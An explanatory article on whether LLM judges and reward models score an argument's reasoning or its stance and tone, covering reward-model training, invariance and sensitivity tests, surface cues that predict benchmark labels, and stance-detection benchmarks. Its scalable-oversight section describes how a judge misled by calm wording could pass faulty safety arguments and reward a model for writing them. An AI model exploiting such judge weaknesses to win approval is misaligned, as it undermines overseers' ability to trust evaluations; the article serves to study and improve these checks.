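# Whether LLM judges and reward models score the argument or its stance and tone

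## LLM judges, reward models, and the difference between argument, stance and tone

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. People use LLMs to write and answer questions, and now also to assess writing, including essays, reviews, debates and the answers of other models. An LLM judge is an LLM prompted to score a text or choose the better of two. A reward model also scores texts, but its developers train it on preferred and rejected answers, then use its scores to train another model.

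An LLM judge or a reward model can reduce a long piece of reasoning to one number. If the user has asked about the substance of the text, that number should depend on the text's claims, reasons and evidence, and on how well the reasons support the claims. It may instead depend on the position the text takes or how it is worded.

### How an LLM judge reaches a verdict

The prompt for an LLM judge contains the text to be assessed and the criterion, such as truth, persuasiveness or soundness. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) follows an earlier survey in treating the judge as a function. Its inputs are the type of evaluation, the criterion, the text and sometimes a reference answer. Its outputs are a result and, in some set-ups, an explanation and suggestions for improvement. *JudgeStealer* (2026) distinguishes three types of evaluation. In pointwise judging,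 the model scores one text at a time. In pairwise judging, it picks the better of two texts, sometimes with the option of a tie. In listwise judging, it ranks a set of texts.

A typical pointwise prompt, such as the template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), describes the model as an expert evaluator and instructs it to rate a response from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. The model writes out its reasoning and then gives a single whole number. Because that number covers all three qualities, a user who sees a 6 cannot tell whether a factual error or a clumsy paragraph lowered it.

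The use of LLMs as judges took its present form with *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). Its pairwise prompt, reprinted in Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), lists six qualities: helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also tells the judge not to be influenced by the order of the answers, their length or the names of the assistants. It includes a general request for impartiality and objectivity, but no specific warning about tone or about answers whose conclusion the judge would reject. Another prompt in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* supplies a reference answer and tells the judge to find and correct mistakes before giving a mark. This gives the judge something besides the wording to check against, but reference answers are seldom available for arguments about public policy.

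### How a reward model learns to score

A standard reward model gets no written criterion. Its training data determine what it rewards, and it usually gives no explanation with its score, as *JudgeStealer* points out. Each training example has a prompt, two answers, and a label for the better answer. The labels come from human annotators, a carefully prompted LLM, or both, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). An LLM judge's verdicts can therefore become training data for a reward model.

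Developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small layer to it. The layer reads the model's internal state at the last token of the answer (a token is a word or a piece of one) and turns it into a single number, r. To connect these numbers with the labelled choices, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that answer A beats answer B as

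$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2 and B a score of 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives A a 0.73 probability of winning. Training compares this prediction with the annotator's label using a loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. A higher loss means a worse prediction. If the annotator chose A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chose B, the model gave the winner a probability of only 0.27, so the loss is 1.31. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all the pairs. This pushes the two scores further apart when the model ranked the pair correctly and toward the opposite order when it didn't, with a stronger push in the second case.

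The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so scores of 12 and 11 would also give 0.73. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), which describes the training as logistic regression on score differences, therefore advises against reading a raw score as an absolute measure of worth.

The formula also leaves out the annotator's reasons. People label preferences under instructions and time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that a labeller may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. If confident answers win more often than hesitant ones in the data, a model can lower its loss by scoring confident wording higher. It can also lower its loss by scoring better reasoning higher, where the labels favour it. A developer cannot tell from the loss alone which of the two the model has learned.

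### Benchmarks, grading and training

Chehbouni and colleagues list three functions for LLM judges: measuring model performance, helping to improve models, and producing or labelling data. Benchmarks are the most familiar case of measurement. AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard and WildBench use an LLM judge to assess models' replies to open-ended requests, which have no answer key. Grading is another case, and *RealMath-Eval* (2026) describes pointwise scoring as the form that suits rubric-based grading and educational feedback. In its task, a judge marks one student's mathematical solution against a reference answer and a rubric, and must decide how much credit to give for partly correct work.

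In training from AI feedback, models supply the preferences. Anthropic introduced a well-known version called Constitutional AI, in which a model reads a prompt, one or more written principles and two candidate answers, and picks the answer that is better and closer to the principles. Developers then train on these picks as they would on human choices. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while model-generated data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a judge's consistent bias toward a certain tone does not, because it favors the same kind of answer each time.

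Developers can also skip the reward model and use the judge's score as the reward. They often give the judge a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest five artifacts for a museum exhibit on ancient mysteries. Some of its ten items concern content, such as the number of artifacts and their cultures of origin. Others concern tone, such as a sense of intrigue and engaging language. Tone is part of that task, so a judge is right to reward it.

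One model can fill several of these roles at once. *MatrixReward* (2026) uses Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to score the answers of the smaller Qwen3-8B during training, and then as the judge on all four evaluation benchmarks. If training taught Qwen3-8B to use wording that the judge favors, its benchmark scores would rise as well. *Rubricon* (2026) also uses one grader, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, for both steps, but in the final test, on 500 held-out health prompts, the model grades answers against criteria that experts wrote. The model therefore doesn't choose those criteria, but it still determines whether an answer meets them.

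### The parts of an argument

Here is a short argument for a congestion charge, a fee that drivers pay to enter a busy part of a city:

> The city should charge drivers to enter the centre at peak hours. Each car that enters at those times slows every other vehicle, and its driver pays nothing for the delay. A charge makes drivers take that delay into account, so those who can travel at another time or by another means will do so, and the buses and remaining cars will move faster. Some drivers have no other way to get to work, but the revenue can pay for more early buses.

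The British philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed a division of arguments into parts in 1958 that fits this text well. The claim is the conclusion that the writer wants to establish, here the first sentence. The grounds are the facts that the writer appeals to: each car delays the others, and its driver does not pay for the delay. The warrant licenses the step from the grounds to the claim. In this text it is the thought that a charge makes drivers count the delay and so leads some of them to travel differently. The rebuttal names circumstances in which the claim might fail, such as drivers who have no alternative. (Other writers use "rebuttal" for the reply to an objection, which here would be the early buses.)

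Toulmin's scheme also includes backing and a qualifier. Backing supports the warrant, for instance with traffic counts from a city that already has a charge. The qualifier is a word such as "probably" or "certainly" that marks how strongly the writer holds the claim. Qualifiers affect both substance and tone. Changing "will move faster" to "may move faster" makes the writer sound less confident, but it also weakens the claim, which then needs less evidence.

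### What makes an argument good

Researchers in computational argumentation mostly divide argument quality into logical, rhetorical and dialectical parts, which *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (Romberg, Maurer and colleagues, 2025) defines. Logical quality, or cogency, requires premises that are worth believing, bear on the conclusion, and together give it enough support. Rhetorical quality, or effectiveness, is the power to persuade a particular audience. It depends on clarity, the order of the points, the author's credibility, a tone that suits the issue, and emotions that make the audience more receptive. Dialectical quality, or reasonableness, depends on whether the audience can accept the argument as a contribution to the wider discussion, whether it helps to settle the issue, and whether it deals with the counterarguments. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment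 of Arguments* (2020) used fifteen scores for each text, covering these three qualities, their eleven components and overall quality.

A judge that lowers an argument's score for its angry tone may thus be right if the criterion is effectiveness, but is wrong if the criterion is cogency. The prompt has to specify which applies, and some researchers' prompts do. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models*, Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin (2026) ask a model to compare two arguments on one kind of quality, and allow only the replies "A", "B" and "Tie". One variant of the prompt breaks logical quality down into questions about the premises, such as which argument's premises give more support to its conclusion.

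This section calls an argument "sound" if it is cogent, meaning that its premises are acceptable and support its claim. Logicians use the word more strictly, for arguments whose premises are true and whose conclusion must follow from them. Few arguments about traffic policy could meet that standard. People can disagree even about whether an argument meets the looser one, and Romberg and colleagues hold that several assessments of the same argument can be valid at once. Deciding what score an argument deserves is often harder than deciding that one version of it should score the same as another, or lower.

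### Stance, sentiment and tone

*Stance Detection* (2023) defines stance as how a person would answer a proposition, and sentiment as positive or negative emotional valence. A writer can support a proposal in negative words, as in "The congestion charge is harsh but necessary," or oppose it in positive ones, as in "It is a lovely idea, and the city should drop it." *Stance Detection on Social Media* (2020) gives real examples, including a tweet that opposes legal abortion in positive language and another that opposes it with no marked sentiment.

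Stance always has a target. The "harsh but necessary" sentence takes a position on the charge but not on the mayor who proposed it. *Structuring the Space of Perspectives* (2026) adds that writers usually convey stance through the structure of their argument, which is why programs that only count words have trouble with it. In the example, the word "but" shows that "necessary" outweighs "harsh".

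Tone is broader than sentiment. It covers the emotion, confidence and register of the wording, apart from what the text claims. Two sentences can be equally negative while one is angry and the other sad. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2025) assigns that difference to a separate task, emotion recognition. Tone, like length, format and the name of a cited source, is a surface cue, a feature that can change while the argument stays the same.

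### One argument in four versions

The congestion-charge argument above is the original. An angry version makes the same claims in the same order:

> For heaven's sake, the city should charge drivers to enter the centre at peak hours! Each wretched car that barges in slows every other vehicle, and its driver pays nothing, nothing at all, for that delay. A charge makes drivers take that delay into account, so those who can travel at another time or by another means will damn well do so, and the buses and remaining cars will move faster at last. Yes, yes, some drivers have no other way to get to work, but the revenue can pay for more early buses!

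The outbursts add fourteen words, so an experimenter who used this pair would have to check that length did not move the score.

The opposite version argues against the charge in a calm tone:

> The city should not charge drivers to enter the centre at peak hours. A flat charge takes a larger share of a low wage than of a high one, and many low-paid workers cannot choose their hours. The city should not speed up some people's journeys by charging those least able to avoid paying, so it should look for another way to cut traffic delays. A charge would cut them, but so can new bus lanes.

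It is as long as the original and has the same parts: a claim, grounds, a warrant, and an objection with a reply. The facts the two texts cite can all be true of the same city. The writers disagree about how to weigh delay against fairness.

The broken version copies the original except for seven words at the start of the third sentence, which now reads:

> Most drivers would hardly notice a charge, so those who can travel at another time or by another means will do so, and the buses and remaining cars will move faster.

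A charge that drivers hardly notice gives them no reason to travel differently. The claim may still be right, but this text no longer supports it, even though the word "so" remains.

| Version | Stance on the charge | Tone | Inference | Score for soundness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | For | Calm | Holds | Starting point |
| Angry | For | Angry | Holds | Same as the original |
| Opposite | Against | Calm | Holds | Same as the original |
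| Broken | For | Calm | Fails | Lower than the original |

The angry version makes exactly the same claims as the original, so it is hard to defend giving the two different soundness scores. The expectation for the opposite version is easier to dispute, because someone has to establish that it is as good as the original, and readers who care more about delay than fairness may honestly disagree. If its score falls only because the judge rejects the conclusion, that is belief-driven scoring, since the judge has assessed whether the conclusion is acceptable when the prompt asked about the reasoning.

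This applies only when the judge is asked to score soundness. If the prompt asks which text would persuade a town meeting, the angry version may deserve a different score from the original. A judge that gave every version a 7 would score the angry and opposite versions correctly but fail to mark down the broken one. For this reason, *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) measures invariance (whether the verdict stays the same when it should) separately from sensitivity (whether it changes when it should).

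### Scalable oversight

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems whose work people cannot fully check. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) describe it as the ability to give models labels, reward signals or critiques that stay reliable after the models reach broadly human-level performance. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) presents this definition alongside one from 2016, which focuses on making effective use of limited human attention in training. Both problems occur in practice because, as *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) observes, an AI agent may act faster than a person can review, or work outside the reviewer's expertise.

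Whether AI companies already practise scalable oversight depends on how broadly one defines the term. *Comprehension Audits* finds no documented case of a leading laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production. But *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) counts Constitutional AI as a scalable oversight method, and Anthropic uses it to train its models.

The difference between argument, stance and tone matters because an overseer who cannot check a piece of work has to rely partly on the case someone makes for it. In debate, for example, two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and the judge assesses their arguments without doing the task. A judge that could not tell the broken version of an argument from the original would also accept a faulty argument that a piece of code is safe, if the wording was calm and the conclusion welcome. If developers then used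 the judge's scores as a reward, they would train the next model to write more arguments of that kind.

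## What a valid test of a judge has to show

Developers usually check an LLM judge by running it more than once or by comparing its verdicts with people's. A judge that gives the broken congestion-charge argument the same score as the original can pass both checks. Repeated runs will agree if the judge makes the same mistake every time, and its verdicts can match people's if the judge and the people both mostly favor, say, the longer text.

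Measurement theory, the study in social science of whether scores reflect what researchers want to measure, separates reliability from validity. Random errors lower reliability, and Chehbouni and colleagues treat systematic errors as a problem of validity. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found a clear case of a repeatable judge with a systematic error. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable, with a test–retest reliability of 0.992 out of 1, but also the most biased by position. When the researchers showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favored one position about 69% of the time.

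### Edits that keep the correct verdict and edits that change it

*A Judge Should Know What Changed*, which researchers at South China University of Technology and the University of Macau released in August 2026, turns validity into something an experimenter can count. The experimenter fixes a criterion, takes a text and edits it. Some edits leave the correct verdict as it was, as the angry rewrite does when the criterion is soundness. Others change the correct verdict, as the seven-word change that breaks the inference does. The paper scores a judge on both:

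$$S = \Pr[J(x) = J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits } T \text{ that keep the correct verdict}$$

$$R = \Pr[J(x) \neq J(Tx)] \quad \text{for edits } T \text{ that change it}$$

Here x is the original text, Tx is the edited text, and J(x) is the judge's verdict on x. The judge's invariance is S and its sensitivity is R. A perfect judge would score 1 on both.

Suppose an experimenter collects 100 sound arguments like the one for the congestion charge and writes an angry and a broken version of each. The judge has to answer "sound" or "unsound". (The experimenter leaves out the opposite versions, whose correct verdict readers may dispute.) Four imaginary judges might do as follows:

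| Judge | Kept its verdict on angry versions | Changed its verdict on broken versions | S | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "sound" | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Ignores anger, misses most breaks | 95 of 100 | 32 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Ignores anger, catches most breaks | 95 of 100 | 90 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

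The judge that always answers "sound" is perfectly invariant without having to read the text, so a high S guarantees nothing about R. An experimenter who wrote only angry versions would also find no difference between the last two judges, although one catches nearly three times as many broken arguments as the other.

The paper's proof that neither number limits the other uses a hypothetical judge. For any s and r between 0 and 1, this judge could keep its verdict on a random share s of the angry versions and change it on a random share r of the broken ones. The angry and broken versions are different texts, so the choice of s does not restrict r. In practice the two numbers may still be related, since a judge that reacts to every small difference will tend to have a low S and a high R. An experimenter has to measure both to find out whether they are related.

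Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing judges by Youden's J, a single statistic that here equals S + R − 1. J is 0 for both judges that ignore the argument, 0.27 for the one that misses most breaks, and 0.85 for the one that catches them. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* argues that no single number can tell a valid judge from a broken one. That claim is too strong, because J does so here. However, J would also be 0.27 for a judge with an S of 0.32 and an R of 0.95. That judge overreacts to tone, while the judge in the table with the same J overlooks bad reasoning, so a developer would need to fix them differently.

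### How the criterion sorts the edits

Whether an edit should change the verdict depends on what the prompt asks the judge to assess. If a newspaper used a judge to check whether readers' letters were civil, rewriting a letter in an angry tone should change the verdict, but breaking its argument should not.

The size of an edit doesn't show whether it changes the claim, either. Replacing "some" with "all" can make a justified claim unjustified, while a complete rewrite may leave the claim as it was. Hedges such as "may" are especially easy to misclassify. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* at first listed added hedges among the harmless edits, but later removed them because a hedge changes how strongly a sentence states its claim, which is what the judges were meant to assess.

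A judge may not apply a criterion separately from others, even when the prompt names it. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B to score answers separately for correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. For most pairs of criteria, the rank correlation between the scores was above 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. The judges may have let style affect their correctness scores, or the better models may have written answers that were both more correct and better styled. Pairs of answers edited to differ only in tone can distinguish these explanations, because the edit should change the style score but not the correctness score.

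### Seven judges and 478 edited sentences

The experiment in *A Judge Should Know What Changed* uses one criterion, whether a scientific sentence claims more than its evidence supports. Suppose a trial in one city supports the sentence "The charge may have shortened bus journeys at peak hours." A writer can overclaim by widening the sentence to cover more cases ("The charge may have shortened all journeys at peak hours") or by strengthening it to make a firmer claim about the same cases ("The charge shortened bus journeys at peak hours").

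One language model wrote twelve types of edit, of which four widen a claim, three strengthen it and five are meant to be harmless. A model from a different family checked that each edit kept the facts the same and changed only what it was supposed to. Three people then labelled all 478 pairs of sentences. They saw each pair in random order with the evidence, without knowing which sentence had been edited, and decided whether either sentence claimed too much. The researchers kept a pair only if the majority's answer matched the purpose of the edit.

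The researchers had a good reason to have people decide whether an edit had widened the claim. In an earlier version of the procedure, an edit passed only if a language model classified it as widening the claim. The model rejected all 12 of the strengthening edits it checked, and each time its response noted the change but said it didn't matter. With that filter, the researchers would have tested the judges only on changes that a language model could already detect.

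On average, two annotators agreed on 85.2% of pairs. The researchers had decided in advance to drop any type of edit with agreement below 75%, which ruled out both types that changed length. Some of the padding included phrases such as "as is well known", which make their own claims. Even after a program filtered these out, one annotator held that describing a thing more precisely changes what a sentence claims about it, and the other two almost never agreed with that. The final set had 246 pairs in which the verdict should change and 96 in which it should not. S is therefore based on 96 changes of formatting, register and clause order, and the experiment cannot show whether these judges favor longer texts.

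The seven judges were Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, Mistral Small 3.2, Nemotron 3 Nano, GLM-4.7 Flash and Llama 4 Scout, all small or low-cost models. A judge can raise its R simply by reacting to smaller differences, but this lowers its S, so comparing raw verdicts would have been unfair. The researchers therefore asked each judge for graded scores and converted them into verdicts using a cut-off chosen for that judge, at which S was at least 0.90.

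On average the judges had an S of 0.945 and an R of 0.319. They kept their verdict after nearly all the harmless edits, and also after about two thirds of the edits that should have changed it. The rates for each type of edit were:

| Edit | Effect on the claim | Pairs | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier ("some" to "all") | Widens | 31 | 0.445 |
| Extension to a neighboring domain | Widens | 25 | 0.445 |
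| One observation restated as a general rule | Widens | 26 | 0.358 |
| Larger population | Widens | 34 | 0.299 |
| Condition removed | Strengthens | 33 | 0.379 |
| Intensifier added ("substantially") | Strengthens | 49 | 0.235 |
| Hedge removed | Strengthens | 48 | 0.210 |
| Clauses reordered | None | 22 | 0.084 |
| Register made more formal | None | 54 | 0.053 |
| Formatting changed | None | 20 | 0.029 |

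A more formal rewrite changed only 5.3% of these judges' verdicts, so they were not scoring mainly by register. But they also missed most changes of substance, so a judge's indifference to tone doesn't show that it follows the argument. The register edits were mild, though. They made plain scientific sentences sound more like a textbook, and none added anger, sarcasm or flattery.

The judges differed widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, 0.561, with an S of 0.917. Llama 4 Scout changed its verdict on 9.3% of the edits that mattered and 2.1% of those that did not, so it behaved much like the judge that always gives the same answer. The cut-off accounts for some of the low sensitivity, because a judge may lower its score after an edit without crossing it. Haiku gave the same sentence the same grade on only 41% of repeats, so its cut-off had to be wide enough to allow for that noise.

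### Widening and strengthening

The judges changed their verdict on 38.3% of the widening edits and 26.2% of the strengthening edits, a gap of 12.1 percentage points. All seven judges changed their verdict more often on the widening edits, although for Llama 4 Scout the difference was only 0.3 points. When the researchers resampled the original sentences to see how much the gap depended on which ones were chosen, it ranged from 5.2 to 18.9 points. Sentence length is unlikely to explain the gap. The judges gave longer sentences slightly better grades, and the widening edits tended to add words, so this preference would have made those edits harder to detect.

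The researchers predicted the gap before the experiment, reasoning that removing a hedge leaves a fluent sentence with no word to mark what is missing. Removing a condition leaves no mark either, yet the judges caught it more often than two of the four widening edits, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Removed conditions may be easier to detect because conditions are longer than hedges. A different grouping, which the researchers tried after the experiment, explained 50% of the variation between types of edit, compared with 40% for the grouping into widening and strengthening. The low detection rates for hedges and intensifiers are therefore better established than the general rule about the two kinds of overclaiming.

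Those low rates matter because overstated papers use this sort of wording. *RIGOURATE* (2026), a study of exaggeration in scientific writing, found that claims that were more overstated contained more words of certainty, such as "will" and "guaranteed", and more words of completeness, such as "fully". Like Toulmin's qualifiers, hedges and intensifiers affect both substance and tone, so a judge that treats "may" only as politeness will miss the difference between a cautious claim and a firm one.

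*A Judge Should Know What Changed* covers four domains but gives no separate figures for each. Overclaiming in a single sentence is also a narrower problem than an unsound argument, and none of the edits broke an inference. The researchers state in the abstract that pressure to be accurate affects widening and strengthening in opposite ways, but in the body of the paper they list that experiment as not done. They also have not tested whether combining several judges, a common remedy for unreliable verdicts, improves R.

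### Other tests with both kinds of edit

The idea of pairing the two kinds of edit comes from CheckList, a method for testing language programs such as sentiment classifiers. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) adapted it from software engineering in *Beyond Accuracy*. At least two studies had measured the sensitivity of judges before *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, which presents itself as the first to do so, to its researchers' knowledge.

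Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, made 1,884 edits that should lower an answer's score and 516 that should not. They covered factual errors, faulty reasoning, ignored instructions and damage to long-form writing, which is a much wider range than overclaiming. The main judge was GPT-4-Turbo, now an old model. When it scored one answer at a time and explained its score, it left the score unchanged after 71% of the harmless edits and 54% of the factual errors. With a grading rubric in the prompt, those figures rose to 96% and 73%. A test of invariance alone would have counted the rubric as a clear improvement, but it also made the judge miss more errors. (The rubric used a scale from 1 to 3, and a wider scale helped slightly.)

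Adding a correct reference answer to the prompt had the opposite effect. GPT-4-Turbo then gave full marks to only 11% of the answers with factual errors and 4% of those with reasoning errors, but it also withheld full marks from 37% of the harmless rewrites.

*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested how accurately GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick judged whether responses were harmful. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about security threats, the judges were right on average about 50% of the time when a response had been rewritten to reverse the correct verdict, and about 73% to 83% of the time when it had been given a new layout. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, they averaged 63% on reversed responses and 50% to 62% on new layouts. Each test used only ten examples per benchmark, so these figures are imprecise, but the HarmBench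 results are a reason not to assume that every judge is more accurate when the layout changes than when the correct verdict does.

### Labels that surface features can predict

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* tests benchmark labels to help explain how judges could agree with them so often yet miss so many changes of substance. The researchers trained simple statistical classifiers to predict which of two answers a benchmark labels as better. One classifier used only the number of words. Another used ten surface measures, such as punctuation, digits and the rate of hedging words, and a third used runs of three to five characters. None could follow an argument, though the third may have picked up a little content, because such runs can include short words.

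The classifiers were right on 54.7% of pairs in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% in MT-Bench, where the labels are people's votes. Guessing would be right on 50%. The paper's fifth public set, HelpSteer2, has ratings of single answers and no pairs. On a dataset that some of the same researchers built, where the label depended on how each answer was produced, the classifiers were right on 99.6% of pairs.

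RewardBench was designed to keep preferred answers from being longer than rejected ones, so that a reward model could not succeed by favoring length, but length still helps pick the winner. The preferred answer is longer in 40.3% of pairs in the released data, so a rule that always picks the shorter answer is right on 59.7%. RM-Bench, which came closest to chance, presents every pair in three styles, so style helps much less in picking the winner.

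A surface feature may predict a label because of an accident in the dataset, because people like the feature, or because it accompanies real quality. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for detecting such features, found that apologetic refusals perfectly predicted the label in the safety part of RewardBench 2. Those labels may all be correct, since refusing is often the right response to a dangerous request, but a judge could match them just by checking for an apology.

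People's votes seem to depend partly on surface features themselves. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analyzed 137,113 comparisons on Compar:IA, a French site where people vote between two models' answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in the use of bold type went with 19% higher odds of winning, after controlling for which model wrote the answer and for other formatting. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length was more strongly associated with people's ratings than any other feature of the answers. Both findings are correlations, and longer answers may also be more complete.

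The 21 judges that Norman and colleagues tested matched between 79% and 85% of the MT-Bench votes, leaving out ties. The surface classifier's 67.4% comes from a slightly different selection of votes, but it is roughly halfway between guessing and the best judge. Agreement with the votes also doesn't separate better judges from worse ones. Norman and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance. OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, which span two years of development, scored 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, whose labels depend on objective correctness, they scored 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606.

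A benchmark's designers can check before publication whether style alone gives away the preferred answers. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) reports that classifiers trained only on style could not reliably tell the preferred answers from the rejected ones. It also tests whether reward models keep their preferences when the answers are paraphrased.

A judge may not use a cue even if the cue predicts the labels. Norman and colleagues found correlations below 0.011 between their judges' verdicts and the difference in length between the answers. To find out what a judge relies on, an experimenter has to change the cue and leave the substance alone, as Xu and Gao (2026) did in *Auditing Failure Attribution*. Their judges read the log of an AI agent's work and had to find the step where the agent went wrong. In one benchmark, the method used to insert the errors had accidentally deleted the agent's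 written reasoning from every step after the error. Picking the last step that contained any reasoning, regardless of what it said, was therefore right 99.7% of the time.

GPT-4.1, which had no training on these labels, found the faulty step in 58.8% of the logs. When Xu and Gao filled the empty steps with plausible reasoning, its accuracy fell by only 4.2 points, so it had not been relying on the empty steps. They also trained two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3-8B, on the benchmark's labels. These scored 99.7% to 100% on the original logs, about 41 points above GPT-4.1, but after the same change the 8B model lost 31 to 36 points and the 1.5B model lost nearly all its accuracy.

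## Stance-detection benchmarks: when models mistake tone or topic for position

A judge has to identify a claim before it can assess whether reasons support that claim. Stance detection tests part of that first step. A model receives a text and a target, such as "the congestion charge", and labels the text as in favor of the target, against it, or neither. Researchers then compare the model's labels with human labels.

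A stance always has a target, so the same text can need opposite labels for different targets. *Stance and Sentiment in Tweets* (Mohammad, Sobhani and Kiritchenko, 2016) gives the example of a tweet that defends the rights of pregnant women. It is in favor of "legalization of abortion" but would be against "pro-life movement". SemEval-2016, a competition between research teams, used the paper's 4,163 labelled tweets on five targets, and researchers still test LLMs on them. In this dataset, the label "neither" mostly means that readers cannot tell what the author thinks. Annotators found evidence of a neutral author in fewer than 1% of the tweets.

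### From a misread position to a wrong score

Suppose a resident supports the congestion charge in gloomy words:

> The congestion charge is harsh, and drivers will resent it. But each car that enters at peak hours slows the others, and its driver pays nothing for the delay. A gentler measure won't persuade drivers to travel at another time, even if they can.

A judge has to score the letter's soundness from 1 to 10, and a careful reader would give it a 7. The judge treats "harsh" and "resent" as signs of opposition, so it interprets the letter as an argument for dropping the city's charge. Unpaid delay is a reason to have a charge, so the judge finds that the writer's evidence contradicts this supposed position and gives the letter a 3. Every step after the initial misreading is reasonable, and a developer who saw only the score might take it for strict marking.

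The same mistake can also raise a score. If a writer gave these reasons and then opposed the charge, the argument would deserve the 3, but a judge that misread its conclusion as support would give it the 7.

Stance-detection benchmarks measure how often a model misidentifies a text's position, but not how often a judge misscores an argument. Even a correct label doesn't show that the model followed the reasons, since a single word such as "necessary" can reveal the position. A judge may also identify the position correctly and then score the argument by it, which takes a different kind of experiment to detect. Most of the benchmark texts are tweets, whereas an essay usually states its position more openly but may also spend whole paragraphs on views the writer rejects.

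### Negative wording and sarcasm

*Large Language Models Meet Stance Detection* (Pangtey, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) reprints a tweet that supports the target "climate change is the real concern" in negative words, calling climate change the world's biggest terror threat. Tweets can also oppose a target in positive words. According to *Stance Detection on Social Media*, 60% of the SemEval tweets on atheism use positive language, yet 63% oppose it, presumably because many of them praise God.

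Mohammad and colleagues measured how well sentiment alone could predict stance. Months after collecting the stance labels, they had people label the same tweets for positive or negative language, without showing them the target. To predict stance from these labels, they counted all positive tweets about a target as "favor" and all negative ones as "against", or the reverse, whichever worked better for that target. This gives an upper limit on the performance of any method that only maps sentiment to stance.

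The predictions were scored with F1, which combines the share of texts given a label that were labeled correctly with the share of texts that should have the label and received it. A perfect score is 100. Averaged over the "favor" and "against" labels and then over the five targets, F1 was 53.1 for predictions based on each text's correct sentiment and 30.5 for random guessing. A simple classifier that used short runs of words and characters scored 58.0, and adding features from sentiment dictionaries lowered this to 56.4. Sentiment therefore helps predict stance, but how much depends on the topic. The sentiment method scored 65.8 on atheism and only 41.3 on abortion.

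Sarcastic writers deliberately use wording that suggests the opposite of their position. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) describes Arabic tweets that use mock congratulations and celebratory prayers to express strong opposition. Older classifiers trained on sentiment tended to label these tweets as "favor". LLMs have also had trouble with sarcasm. Song and colleagues cite a test in which GPT-4 came close to human performance on sentiment and political stance but not on sarcasm.

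### Positions that the text leaves unstated

One tweet in the SemEval project reads "Jeb Bush is the only sane candidate in this republican lineup." It doesn't name Donald Trump, but a reader can infer that its author is against him. About 27% of the tweets that oppose their target express an opinion about someone or something else. The best simple classifier that Mohammad and colleagues built scored 62.5 on tweets that expressed an opinion about the target and 37.9 on those about someone or something else.

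Inferring a writer's stance can take several steps. *Stance Detection with Collaborative Role-Infused LLM-Based Agents* (Lan, Gao et al., 2023) discusses a tweet that calls it a problem when people cannot understand feminism even after a calm explanation. The reader has to infer first that the writer thinks people should understand feminism, and then that the writer probably supports it. A model that relies only on the words "problem" and "cannot" will get the stance wrong.

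Models may also miss the position altogether. In *Zero-Shot Stance Detection in the Wild* (2026), a version of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B trained for the task labelled a post neutral even though it compared something about Apple to "a lady from a good family marrying a cowherd".

### Labels guessed without reading the target

A model can score well on some benchmarks without being given the target. In *tWT–WT*, Kaushal, Saha and Ganguly (2021) used BERT, an early language model, to train two classifiers on tweets about company mergers. One was given the tweet and the target, and the other only the tweet. Both scored 72.0 on mergers not in their training data, close to the 73.6 that the dataset's creators had estimated for human experts.

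A tweet's label should depend on which merger is the target. One tweet reported that analysts thought the Aetna–Humana merger probable and the Anthem–Cigna merger unlikely, so its correct label is "support" for the first and "refute" for the second. But only 2% of the tweets had different labels for different targets, and individual words were strong clues to the labels of many others. "Block", for example, appeared in about 22% of the tweets labelled "refute".

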